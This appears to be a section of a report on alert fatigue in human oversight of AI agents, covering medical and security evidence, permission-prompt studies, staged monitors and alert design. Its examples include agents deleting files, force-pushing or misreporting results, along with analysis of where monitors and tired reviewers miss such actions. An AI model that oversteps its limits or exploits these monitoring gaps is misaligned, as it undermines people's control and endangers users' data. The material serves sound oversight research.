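The Chrome surveys showed each person one warning. Someone who oversees agents may receive dozens of alerts a week, and even a very clear explanation is useless to a person who has stopped reading alerts. *Alert fatigue* is the decline in attention and accuracy that comes from receiving many alerts, most of which need no action. To demonstrate it, researchers have to show that people handle similar alerts worse after receiving many than they did before. Counting ignored alerts isn't enough, because people may have been right to ignore them.

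### Conditions that resemble alert fatigue

*Overload* means having more alerts than time. If an overseer receives 30 true alerts in an hour and each takes five minutes, 18 will have to wait, however attentive the overseer is. More staff would solve this, but a more precise monitor would not, because there are no false alerts to remove. Fatigue can set in even when there is enough time for every alert. An overseer who gets six alerts an hour, nearly all false, could spend ten minutes on each, but after a month may close them within seconds. That overseer mainly needs fewer false alarms.

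Distrust can be a sound judgement about an unreliable alarm. Researchers call it the *cry-wolf effect* when false alarms make people respond more slowly or not at all. Suppose a rule about bulk deletions has fired 200 times, always because an agent was emptying a temporary folder. An overseer who knows this may close the rule's alerts unread and still examine all the others carefully. If the developers repair the rule and publish its new record, the overseer has a reason to start reading its alerts again. A better record would help a fatigued overseer less, because they also miss alerts from monitors they trust. A clinician in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, made the same distinction, saying the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". False alarms can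 cause both distrust and fatigue, so one person may well have both.

Unlike alert fatigue, *automation bias* usually leads people to believe the software. Suppose an overseer's first alert warns that an agent is deleting a live database. The overseer stops the agent without opening the change request, which would have shown that the team had approved the deletion. Fatigue can't explain a mistake on a first alert, and a tired overseer would more likely have dismissed it. Cutting false alarms could strengthen automation bias by making the monitor seem more trustworthy. The overseer needs evidence they can check independently. According to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even if they would do better to ignore it.

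*Approval fatigue* concerns routine permission requests rather than alerts. A developer might click "yes" on 40 file edits in a row and still read every security alert with care. A more accurate monitor wouldn't reduce these requests, because no monitor triggered them. The developer needs fewer requests about harmless edits, or requests that show what each edit will do.

### Drug-safety alerts in hospitals

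The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. When a doctor prescribes electronically, software checks the order for problems such as allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and may interrupt with an alert. The doctor can then change the order or *override* the alert and go ahead anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a more recent study of two Saudi hospitals, found that clinicians overrode 95% of 4.4 million alerts. The software there produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered for inpatients.

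Many of these overrides were appropriate. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors judged afterward whether overrides had been appropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts that clinicians overrode | Overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
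| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

Clinicians often explained that they would monitor the patient, or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. The software may not have had that information. The range for drug interactions is so wide that it probably reflects differences in hospitals, alert settings and standards of judgement as much as in doctors' attention. All five studies that looked at harm to patients reported more of it after inappropriate overrides.

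*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers 24,849 drug interaction alerts in American primary care between 2009 and 2011. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of those that remained. The researchers reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often. They judged 338 of these 496 overrides (68%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to dangers such as sharp falls in blood pressure. The sample contains only frequent overriders, so it doesn't give an error rate for clinicians in general. But a high override rate is hard to interpret, since most overrides were appropriate even in this group.

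#### What makes clinicians accept fewer alerts

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two explanations of alert fatigue. One is *cognitive overload*, in which clinicians receive too much information to pick out the useful alerts. The other is *desensitization*, in which people respond less and less to an alert because they have seen it so often. Removing uninformative alerts should help with overload, while changing an alert's appearance might help with desensitization.

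The study covered three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. They contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as notices that a vaccination was due, and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them.

Clinicians' acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder they received per visit. It was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits made no detectable difference, so general busyness doesn't explain the pattern.

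Both reductions are relative. Suppose a clinician accepts 25% of reminders when there are two per visit. If each extra reminder really caused a 30% drop, the clinician would accept 17.5% at three per visit and about 12% at four. That comes to 0.50, 0.53 and 0.49 accepted reminders per visit, so adding the fourth would slightly reduce the number accepted. The typical clinician in the study received 3.2 reminders per visit.

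But the records can't establish that cause. Ancker and colleagues mostly compared clinicians with one another, and those with many reminders may have differed in other ways, such as how often people interrupted them. Nobody checked which reminders clinicians were right to reject. After overriding a reminder once, clinicians overrode later repeats 88% of the time, compared with 52% after accepting the first one. That could be fatigue or a consistent decision about a patient who doesn't want the vaccine.

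To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues tracked six new reminders from the time they were introduced. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccination reminder for older patients, possibly because many of those patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. This is weak evidence against desensitization, because the clinicians already received thousands of reminders a year and may have been too unresponsive for acceptance to fall much further. But Ancker and colleagues also cite a trial in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

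Drug alerts could not settle the question either. The typical clinician accepted practically none of them, so acceptance had no room to fall.

Nurses face similar problems with wearable monitors of patients' vital signs. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies of alerts from such devices. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some hospitals, staff deliberately turned alarms off.

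### Experiments with false alarms

In a laboratory, researchers can control how many alarms are false, as Breznitz did in experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). Participants expected a shock, and three successive warnings led up to it over three minutes. They could protect themselves at any time before the shock, and most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz studied the effects of false alarms on fear and on protective behaviour separately. The distinction matters for overseers too, because someone may feel little concern about an alert and still follow the procedure.

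The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) reports that a high share of false alarms makes public hazard warnings less effective over time at getting people to act in advance.

Later experiments measured how closely people's response rates follow an alarm system's precision, the share of its alarms that are true. Bliss (1993), in *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon*, gave 138 students alarms of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate that the alarms were true, which is called *probability matching*. The other 10% responded to nearly all alarms or nearly none.

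Probability matching does badly when people can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true and a person responds to a random 25%, the person catches only a quarter of the real problems and makes the correct decision 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). The person would be correct 75% of the time by ignoring every alarm, and would catch every problem that set off an alarm by responding to all of them.

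#### Giving people a way to check

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) had 256 participants work in a simulated chemical plant, where they ordered supplies and judged containers of product with the help of an alarm system that flagged substandard ones. In every condition, the system flagged 80% of bad containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how common bad containers were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were true. Participants gained two points for each correct decision about a container and lost two for each wrong one.

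The experiments differed in whether participants could check an alarm against other data and in how much other work they had. The last column covers participants whose alarms were true only 10% of the time.

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check an alarm? | Other tasks | Response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | 1 | By the second half, responded to about 16% of alarms |
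| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | 1 | Checked almost all alarms |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | 1 | Still checked most alarms |
| 4 | 60 | Yes | 2 | Ignored most alarms |

The cry-wolf effect was strong when participants could not check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 people in the first experiment whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of their alarms. When participants could check, hardly anyone ignored that many, and people whose alarms were 90% false made the right decision 98% of the time. Nearly doubling the time a check took made only a small difference. Adding another task had a larger effect, and some participants again ignored alarms.

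Checking alarms reduced how much other work participants completed. Among participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, those who could check completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment. An overseer who checks every doubtful alert will likewise get less other work done.

These experiments are better evidence about distrust than about fatigue. The researchers told participants how reliable the alarms were, and the main part of the first experiment took less than half an hour. Participants who ignored alarms were mostly acting on what they knew about the alarms' reliability. The fourth experiment shows that a heavier workload can bring back the cry-wolf effect, but half an hour is too short to show what months of false alarms would do.

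#### The 70% threshold

An unreliable aid can also be worse than no aid. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of earlier experiments and estimated that this happens below about 70% reliability. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, redid the analysis more formally with 12 studies that compared people using an imperfect aid with people working without one. They estimated the threshold at 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%.

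The 70% threshold is for reliability, the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly, including the many harmless cases in which it raises no alert. It is not a rule that 70% of alerts must be true. The monitor in the earlier base-rate example classified 99.9% of sessions correctly, yet more than 99% of its alerts were false. Rein and colleagues looked for a similar threshold for precision, the share of alerts that are true, and could not find one.

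They had the same difficulty with the system they wanted to assess, which warns air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close. The system was well above the threshold if they credited it for every pair of aircraft it correctly left unflagged, and below the threshold if they did not. A developer who monitors agents could similarly make almost any monitor pass by including enough harmless sessions in the calculation.

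A single reliability figure also doesn't show which mistakes an aid makes. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked where people looked while flying simulated drones with two versions of an aid, each 60% reliable. Only the version that tended to raise false alarms had an effect resembling alert fatigue, as people took longer to turn to an alert. With the version that tended to miss problems, people looked less at the ground they were supposed to be surveying because they had to watch the drone's systems themselves.

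### Is it rational to ignore alarms that are mostly false?

If nine alarms in ten are false, ignoring them all seems sensible rather than a failure of attention. The first chemical-plant experiment supports this. When participants couldn't check an alarm and fewer than half of the alarms were true, ignoring them was the best way to score points and left more time for the other task. Manzey and colleagues call this a rational choice, "albeit not with respect to safety".

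The scoring in that experiment made a miss as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is instead 50 times as bad, the threshold worked out earlier is about 2%, so alarms that are true 10% of the time are well worth answering. The overseer may still prefer to ignore them, because answering takes the overseer's time, while the files at risk may be somebody else's. Whether ignoring them is rational therefore depends partly on whose interests we count.

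Even so, an overseer could reasonably skip a class of alerts that has never been right. The harm arises when true alerts look the same as false ones. If an overseer receives the alert "potentially unintended destructive activity" 99 times for temporary folders and once for machine 5, and decides to skip such alerts, they will also skip the one for machine 5 without having judged it harmless. If the alert named the machine, the same overseer could keep ignoring temporary folders and still stop the deletion on machine 5. The chemical-plant participants behaved much like this once they could tell true alarms from false ones.

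The objection also doesn't account for people who intend to read an alert carefully and then fail to. An overseer who deliberately ignores alerts should pay attention to a new kind that is true 90% of the time. If the overseer rushes through the new alerts too, rational distrust is no longer a good explanation.

### Measures from security operations

Companies' security teams review streams of alerts for a living, and their research has produced the most explicit measures of fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues define three in their survey:

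- The *uninvestigated rate* is the share of alerts on which the analyst never reaches a decision.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless alerts that the analyst wrongly labels as malicious.
- The *decline in decision quality* is ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is the share of alerts that the analyst classifies correctly after t hours of a shift.

In their account, fatigue emerges when at least one of these measures exceeds a limit the organisation has set, and severe fatigue often involves all three. The second measures mistakes by the analyst, while the false alarm rate used so far measures mistakes by the monitor.

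All three can miss the most dangerous kind of fatigue. In an invented example, an analyst receives 100 alerts in the first hour of a shift and 100 in the last, with five real attacks in each hour. By the last hour, the analyst is closing every alert as harmless without reading it.

| | First hour | Last hour |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks caught | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Harmless alerts labelled malicious | 10 of 95 | 0 of 95 |
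| Uninvestigated rate | 0% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 10.5% | 0% |
| Correct decisions | 89% | 95% |

Decision quality, as the formula calculates it, has improved by six percentage points, although the analyst now misses every attack. The uninvestigated rate stays at zero because closing an alert counts as a decision. A team that wants to detect fatigue should therefore also measure the share of true alerts that analysts wrongly dismiss. The uninvestigated rate also rises whenever more alerts arrive than people can open, which may only be overload rather than fatigue.

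The field evidence that analysts' decisions get worse is mostly qualitative. Ndichu and colleagues rely on research in which analysts described their own experience, and on similar reports from practitioners. Analysts cope with the number of alerts by suppressing whole categories, skimming by severity, or trusting the severity score that the tool assigns. Relying on that score could be a sign of fatigue or automation bias, or it could be a sensible way to set priorities. Real attacks are rare among the alerts, which is a reason to expect fatigue but not a measurement of analysts' attention.

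The survey covers 119 publications, 87 of which form its core. Few of those 87 tested a system in real operations, and most relied on public datasets, simulations or limited data. Such tests can show that software sorts alerts well, but not whether the analysts who receive the remaining alerts become less tired.

### People who review AI agents

For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing file access. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without demonstrated harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

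Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, sometimes called "YOLO mode", so the agent could act without asking. In 31, the request for approval was uninformative. Six reports had both problems.

Neither figure counts cases of approval fatigue, because users with automatic approval no longer received requests that they could read carelessly. Zhong and colleagues explain that some users accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests in a session. Fatigue may well have led many of them to switch the requests off, but others may have wanted to save time from the start.

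An uninformative approval request can mislead a user who isn't fatigued. In one example, a user asked OpenAI's Codex to replace a single word in a file, and Codex requested approval for a long shell script. In another, the request showed only a routine-looking command to run a setup program, and approving it also authorised whatever code was hidden in that program. Zhong and colleagues propose showing people which files a command has changed and letting them undo the changes, instead of asking them to judge the command in advance.

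The sample is good evidence that these failures happen and of how they happen. It can't show how often they happen, because nobody counted the sessions that went well or the requests that led a user to stop something harmful. The 105 reports are 36% of the collection, but that doesn't mean human review fails 36% of the time. The 80 reports, which are 28% of the collection, also don't show that automatic approval is riskier. If half of all sessions ran with automatic approval, 28% would be lower than expected.

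The reports also overrepresent certain people and certain kinds of harm. GitHub supplied 205 of them, so software developers probably make up most of the sample. Where the reports made it clear, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately, but people can't report damage they never discover. Security researchers reported the cases in which the user remained unaware.

#### Many agents at once

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe *oversight saturation*. This happens when agents act faster and in greater numbers than the people overseeing them can follow. If one agent asks for 12 decisions an hour, its overseer has five minutes for each. With ten such agents, the overseer has 30 seconds. (The numbers are invented.)

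Reid and colleagues expect this pressure to cause several problems. Reviewers trust the agents' output too much and stop forming their own view of the task. After repeated requests, they check less carefully and eventually approve by reflex. Some disengage altogether, and over time they may lose the skills they need to judge the work. This can go on for a long time before a serious failure gets through, so the absence of failures doesn't prove that reviewers are still paying attention.

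The account is plausible, but it rests on earlier research about people and automation and adds no new measurements. It also groups overload, automation bias and approval fatigue together as "saturation". A company with saturation would still have to find out which of these problems it had, because hiring more reviewers would give people more time but might not make them more sceptical of the agents.

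#### How thin the direct evidence is

None of these works measured whether people get worse at judging alerts about AI agents as the alerts accumulate. The best data come from studies of doctors and from short experiments with students. The nearest result on agents comes from the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people were vigilant only briefly after a visible failure. This suggests how quickly vigilance can fade after a warning, but it doesn't show what a long series of false warnings does.

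The medical findings may not fully apply to alerts about AI systems. A doctor often knows something about the patient that the software doesn't, and the user of an agent similarly knows what the instruction meant. But a security team that receives alerts about other people's agents lacks this knowledge, and may find it harder to tell which alerts to dismiss.

A direct test of whether false alarms cause alert fatigue would give two groups the same number of alerts, mostly false for one group and mostly true for the other. Researchers would place equally difficult true alerts near the beginning and the end, and compare how many each group wrongly dismissed at each point. If wrong dismissals rose more in the group with mostly false alerts, that would suggest that false alarms, rather than the number of alerts, explain the difference.

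When failures are rare, such a test requires people to read many alerts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of true alerts that people catch, researchers would need about 200 true alerts at the beginning and another 200 at the end. If only one alert in 100 were true, as it might be in real use, participants would have to read about 20,000 alerts each time.

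## Sending fewer alerts without missing failures

A cautious designer might have a monitor alert the overseer whenever there is any doubt. The argument for doing so has two premises:

1. An overseer may catch a deviation that raises an alert, but will rarely catch one that doesn't.
2. Reading an extra alert doesn't make the overseer any worse at judging the others.

Extra alerts won't necessarily increase the number of deviations the overseer catches, because the quality of people's reviews depends on how many they have to do.

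Claude Code now defaults to auto mode, which replaces most approval requests with an automated check. Before making that change, Anthropic tested how often people block dangerous commands when asked to approve them. It had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At those rates, if a filter hid half of the dangerous commands but kept every session short, users would block about 8.5% of all dangerous commands, more than the 5% they would block late in a long session with no filter. The testers were not working on their own projects, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, so the drop may not be entirely due to fatigue.

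### A model of a reviewer who tires

*Reviewer capacity* is the number of alerts a person can examine in a period before the quality of their decisions falls. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens beyond that point. After n reviews, the chance that the reviewer judges a dangerous action correctly is

r(n) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

where C is the capacity. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to C, then loses two percentage points with each further review until reliability reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25:

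- after 25 reviews, r = 1 − 0.02 × 0 = 1
- after 50 reviews, r = 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5
- after 65 reviews, r = 1 − 0.02 × 40 = 0.2

Turan applied the model to 125 actions that a coding agent might take, 83 of them labelled dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score, and every action above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Dangerous actions could get through because they scored below the threshold or because the reviewer was tired.

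| Capacity C | Best share of actions to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through when the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the best policy was to send 80 of the 125 actions. Sending all 125 ensured that the monitor missed nothing, but the reviewer made enough extra mistakes to outweigh this benefit. When Turan left fatigue out of the calculation, the best policy was to send almost everything.

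The fatigue is simulated and the reviewers get no breaks, so the simulation can't show that real reviewers tire at this rate. The set of actions is small and deliberately difficult, and the labels are Turan's own. A language model also labelled the actions while playing three different reviewers, and the three sets of labels agreed only moderately with each other (Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. The percentages are therefore not forecasts, but the simulation does show that if reviewers tire quickly enough, extra alerts beyond some point let more risky actions through.

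### Filtering alerts in stages

Raising the threshold on a single monitor reduces false alarms but misses more deviations. Staged monitoring, as in OpenAI's layers, can offer a much better tradeoff because each new check adds evidence about the sessions that earlier checks flagged.

Suppose that a company again has ten million sessions, of which 100 contain a real deviation. Stage 1 catches 98% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Stage 2 checks only what stage 1 flagged, with a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 0.5%. Stage 3 checks what is left, with a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%. (The rates are invented.)

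| Stage | Sessions checked | Bad sessions passed on | Harmless sessions passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000,000 | 98 | 99,999 |
| 2 | 100,097 | 93.1 | 500 |
| 3 | 593 | 88.4 | 25 |

The overseer receives about 113 alerts, 88 of them true, so precision is 78%. Recall is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 88%, which is lower than the recall of any single stage. The single monitor in the earlier example caught 95 bad sessions but raised 10,000 false alarms. If a miss counts as 50 false alarms, the three stages reduce the total from the equivalent of 10,250 false alarms to about 600. Stage 3 runs on only 593 sessions, so it can be slow and expensive.

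Of the roughly 12 bad sessions that the stages miss, stage 1 misses two and the later stages miss almost five each. Those missed by stage 3 are by far the easiest to find, because it rejects only about 480 sessions and about one in 100 of these is bad. The two that stage 1 misses are among 9.9 million rejected sessions. A company with a few days for an audit should therefore start with stage 3's rejections, and check a random sample of stage 1's for kinds of failure that it never flags.

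#### When the stages make the same mistakes

Multiplying the rates is correct only if the stages err independently. Suppose an agent clears out a test database called "production-copy". The session is harmless, but the name could mislead any model that reads the commands. The results below assume that stage 2 repeats some of stage 1's false alarms for reasons like this and judges the rest independently.

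| Share of stage 1's false alarms that stage 2 repeats | False alarms that reach the overseer | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 78% |
| 1% | 75 | 54% |
| 10% | 522 | 14% |

Even a 1% overlap triples the false alarms. A developer who tests stage 2 on ordinary sessions would not notice this, because in practice stage 2 receives the sessions that stage 1 has wrongly flagged. The developer has to measure stage 2's false alarm rate on those sessions.

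If stage 2 tends to miss the same bad sessions as stage 1, it misses fewer of the bad sessions that reach it, and overall recall may be higher than 88%. But no later stage can recover the sessions stage 1 missed, and an audit that uses a similar model would probably miss them too.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on AI systems that test computer defences, warns that two stages using models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, even with different prompts. If their errors overlap completely, the second stage adds nothing. The paper recommends that the second stage use a model from another provider, a different kind of evidence, or a rule that checks something the first model cannot fake. The fixed rule about unnamed machines would be a rule of this kind.

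#### Anthropic's two stages

The check behind auto mode has two stages, and real figures are available for them. Both stages use the same model and nearly the same prompt. The first answers yes or no immediately and leans towards blocking, while the second reasons about the actions the first flagged.

| | Harmless actions wrongly flagged | Real overstepping missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
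| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, so reasoning evidently made its judgements differ usefully from those of the first stage. The second stage also cleared about one in nine of the dangerous actions that the first had caught. The figures for missed actions come from only 52 cases, so the true miss rate for the two stages together could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

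Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to a project) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Adding a third stage where the same model reasons for longer might well repeat this mistake. Asking the user about that one action would be more reliable.

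### Choosing which alerts to review first

Even after filtering, there may be more alerts than anyone can read. The usual solution is to start with those most likely to be true. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this wastes reviews on problems that the reviewer cannot fix. They rank AI-generated answers by

review value = (risk × fixability × harm) / cost of review

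where risk is the estimated chance that the answer is wrong, and fixability is a number from 0 to 1 for how clearly the evidence points to a correction.

The same formula could rank alerts about agents. (The numbers are invented, with equal harm and review cost.)

| Alert | Risk | Fixability | Review value |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent has finished deleting files, and no copies exist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
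| An agent may be about to delete files | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The overseer should open the second alert first, although it is less likely to be true, because there is still something to save.

Park and colleagues compared ranking by risk with ranking by review value on 720 answers about financial reports and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong, and only 144 could be reviewed. The risk ranking selected about 142 wrong answers for review, and the value ranking selected 144. But the evidence allowed a definite correction for only about 43 of the wrong answers selected by risk, compared with 102 of those selected by value. This left 88% of all the wrong answers uncorrected with the risk ranking and 72% with the value ranking. No people took part, and the researchers themselves set how fixable each type of error was, so the experiment shows what such a ranking does when those settings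 are roughly right.

It also shows how a sensible ranking can hide a whole type of failure. The 60 wrong answers that overstated how far the evidence applied had the lowest fixability, and in the run that Park and colleagues broke down by error type, none of them were included in the 144 reviews. A company that ranked its alerts this way could go months without reviewing, for example, agents that misreport their results. It would prevent this by using a tenth of all its reviews for alerts below the cutoff, chosen at random from each type.

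The order of review also matters in Turan's model. The formula implies that if all 83 dangerous actions had come first, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 who read all 125 would have let through about 37% of the dangerous ones, fewer than under the best threshold. Real alerts arrive throughout the day, so an overseer can sort only those already waiting.

The monitor can have a limited budget too, and checking every step with a language model is expensive when several agents work together. *AgentSoV* (2026) measures only the stages that best distinguish between the possible sources of a fault.

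### Grouping repeated alerts

An agent stuck in a loop can set off the same rule dozens of times. Software can group these alerts by a key, such as the combination of agent, rule and target, and add each new match to the existing alert instead of sending another. The overseer then gets, for example, one message that the agent has tried to delete the same temporary folder 40 times in ten minutes, which is more informative than any of the 40 alerts alone.

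The choice of key determines what the group can hide. If the key contains only the agent and the rule, the agent's 41st deletion just raises the count from 40 to 41, even if it is in the customer database. Including the target in the key would produce a new alert for that deletion. The software should also send a new alert when the severity rises or when a group the overseer has closed starts growing again.

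Anthropic uses a form of grouping in auto mode. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. The software stops the agent and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session. This rule suits blocked actions because the first two blocks have already prevented the harm. It would be a poor rule for asynchronous alerts because the agent could complete two deletions before anyone heard about them.

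Another method is to suppress alerts caused by a known problem. If an outage makes 50 agents fail at once, the overseer needs an alert about the outage, not one for each agent. Google has had only limited success with elaborate suppression rules, because its infrastructure keeps changing and the rules go out of date. It commonly uses simple ones, such as ignoring slow responses from a data centre that engineers have deliberately taken out of service. However, one of the 50 agents might respond to the outage by searching for another way to get access, so the rule should suppress only alerts about the failures and not alerts about what the agents do next.

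### Reserving pages for urgent action

Severity levels reduce interruptions by sending only some alerts to a person's phone as pages. Google's rule is that each page should be urgent, require action and human intelligence, and concern a new problem. If the response is always the same, software should carry it out. Google's engineers estimate that they can respond with urgency only a few times a day.

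Under this rule, the system should log an upload that the monitor blocked if the agent has moved on, and page someone if an agent is removing files from a machine the user never named. The rule can fail when someone applies it too literally. If an agent is exploring other people's machines but hasn't damaged anything, the overseer may not know what to do, but somebody should still look at it that day, so the alert could be a ticket with a deadline. An agent that deletes the wrong files for the third time is also no longer a new problem, but the files are just as much at risk.

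Too many alerts can hide real problems, as Google's team for Bigtable, a large storage system, found. The team received emails when average performance approached its target and pages when it missed the target. There were so many of both that engineers spent much of their time looking for the few that mattered, and they often missed problems that affected users. They turned off the emails and temporarily switched to a more lenient target based on the 75th percentile, the response time that three quarters of requests stay within. This gave them time to repair the underlying faults. The slowest quarter of requests could now get even slower without triggering a page, but that was tolerable for a limited time.

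Severity levels become less useful when too many alerts have the highest one. A common target in industry is for about 80% of alarms to be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Hills compared one company's alarm records with the industrial standards and found that high-priority alarms were five to six times as common as the standard allowed. Engineers have a reason to set high priorities, because nobody wants to have given a low priority to an alarm that came before an accident. A company can counter this by limiting the share of alerts at the top level, so that raising one type means lowering another. It should also review a sample of low-priority alerts every week for any that deserved a higher level.

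### Limits on alerts per person

Industrial plants have numerical targets for how many alarms one operator should receive. According to Chemical Engineering, a trade magazine, plants base their targets on ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 and EEMUA 191, and often copy them directly. EEMUA 191 is an engineering association's guide to alarm design, first published in 1999, and its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Emerson, which makes control systems, gives these typical values:

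| Measure for one operator | Target | Action needed above |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1–2 | 3 |
| Average alarms per day | Under 288 | 432 |
| 10-minute periods with more than 10 alarms | Under 1% | 5% |

ABB, another maker of control systems, cites a stricter figure from EEMUA 191, an average of less than one alarm per 10 minutes in steady operation. After a major upset, there should be fewer than ten in the first 10 minutes.

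Plants limit bursts separately because a daily average can hide them. An operator who received 120 alarms in 10 minutes and none for the rest of the day would be well within the daily target, but would have five seconds for each alarm. Engineers call such a burst an *alarm flood*. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, says a flood might begin when there are more than ten alarms in 10 minutes and end when there are fewer than five in 10 minutes.

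These numbers would be far too high for most alerts about agents. A plant operator who knows the equipment may respond to an alarm in a minute or two, while an overseer may have to read a user's instructions and a long series of commands. If this takes 15 minutes, one alert every 10 minutes is more than a person can handle. An overseer with six hours a day for reviews could examine at most 24 alerts, and should receive fewer to leave time for bursts of alerts.

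Better explanations would raise that number. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a reviewer who receives only a risk score must either repeat the monitor's investigation or accept its verdict unchecked. If quoted evidence cut a review from 15 minutes to five, the same overseer would have time for 72 alerts a day, though fatigue might lower the limit.

A company that limits how many alerts an overseer receives must also decide what happens to alerts beyond the limit. If the software discards them or leaves them in a queue overnight, the overseer can miss a real problem. The company could instead send them to a second person or pause the agent until somebody is free. Pausing means the agent gets less work done, which is a useful sign that the company is running more agents than it can oversee.

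*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that decides whether a person or an AI model should classify each image in a series. The program counts the cases the person has already received and keeps the total between an upper and a lower limit. The study's simulated reviewer improves with practice and then tires. In one version, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and then falls towards 70%. If real reviewers also need to warm up, a person who receives one alert a week may be worse at judging it than someone who sees several a day.

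When the simulated reviewer is tired, the program gives even difficult images to the AI. That works because the AI can supply an answer. A tired reviewer's alerts should go to another person instead. An alert reaches a person only after automated checks have failed to clear it, so returning it to those checks would amount to dismissing it.

### Learning from dismissed alerts

Developers can use dismissed alerts to improve the monitor. If an overseer has closed 200 alerts about temporary folders as harmless, a developer can write an exception for those folders or retrain the monitor on the overseer's decisions. This removes false alarms that changing the threshold for all alerts could not remove without also losing true alarms.

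A dismissal doesn't always mean that the alert was false. The overseer may have been tired, or may have closed it because it was too late to do anything. If the monitor learns from one person's mistaken dismissal to stop sending similar alerts, it will keep missing those failures, because nobody will receive the evidence that would correct the mistake.

*Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) includes a simulated overseer that shows how this can happen. It starts with a trust level of 0.5 in each type of task and watches half of the episodes. Every clean episode it watches raises its trust by 0.1. After five of these, trust reaches its maximum of 0.95, and the overseer watches only 5% of episodes. If it sees a failure that calls for intervention, its trust resets to zero and it watches everything, but it misses failures in episodes it doesn't watch. If the agent began to fail every time after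 trust reached the maximum, the overseer would take 20 episodes on average to notice. The researchers chose these rules for a test, so the rules don't describe how real people behave.

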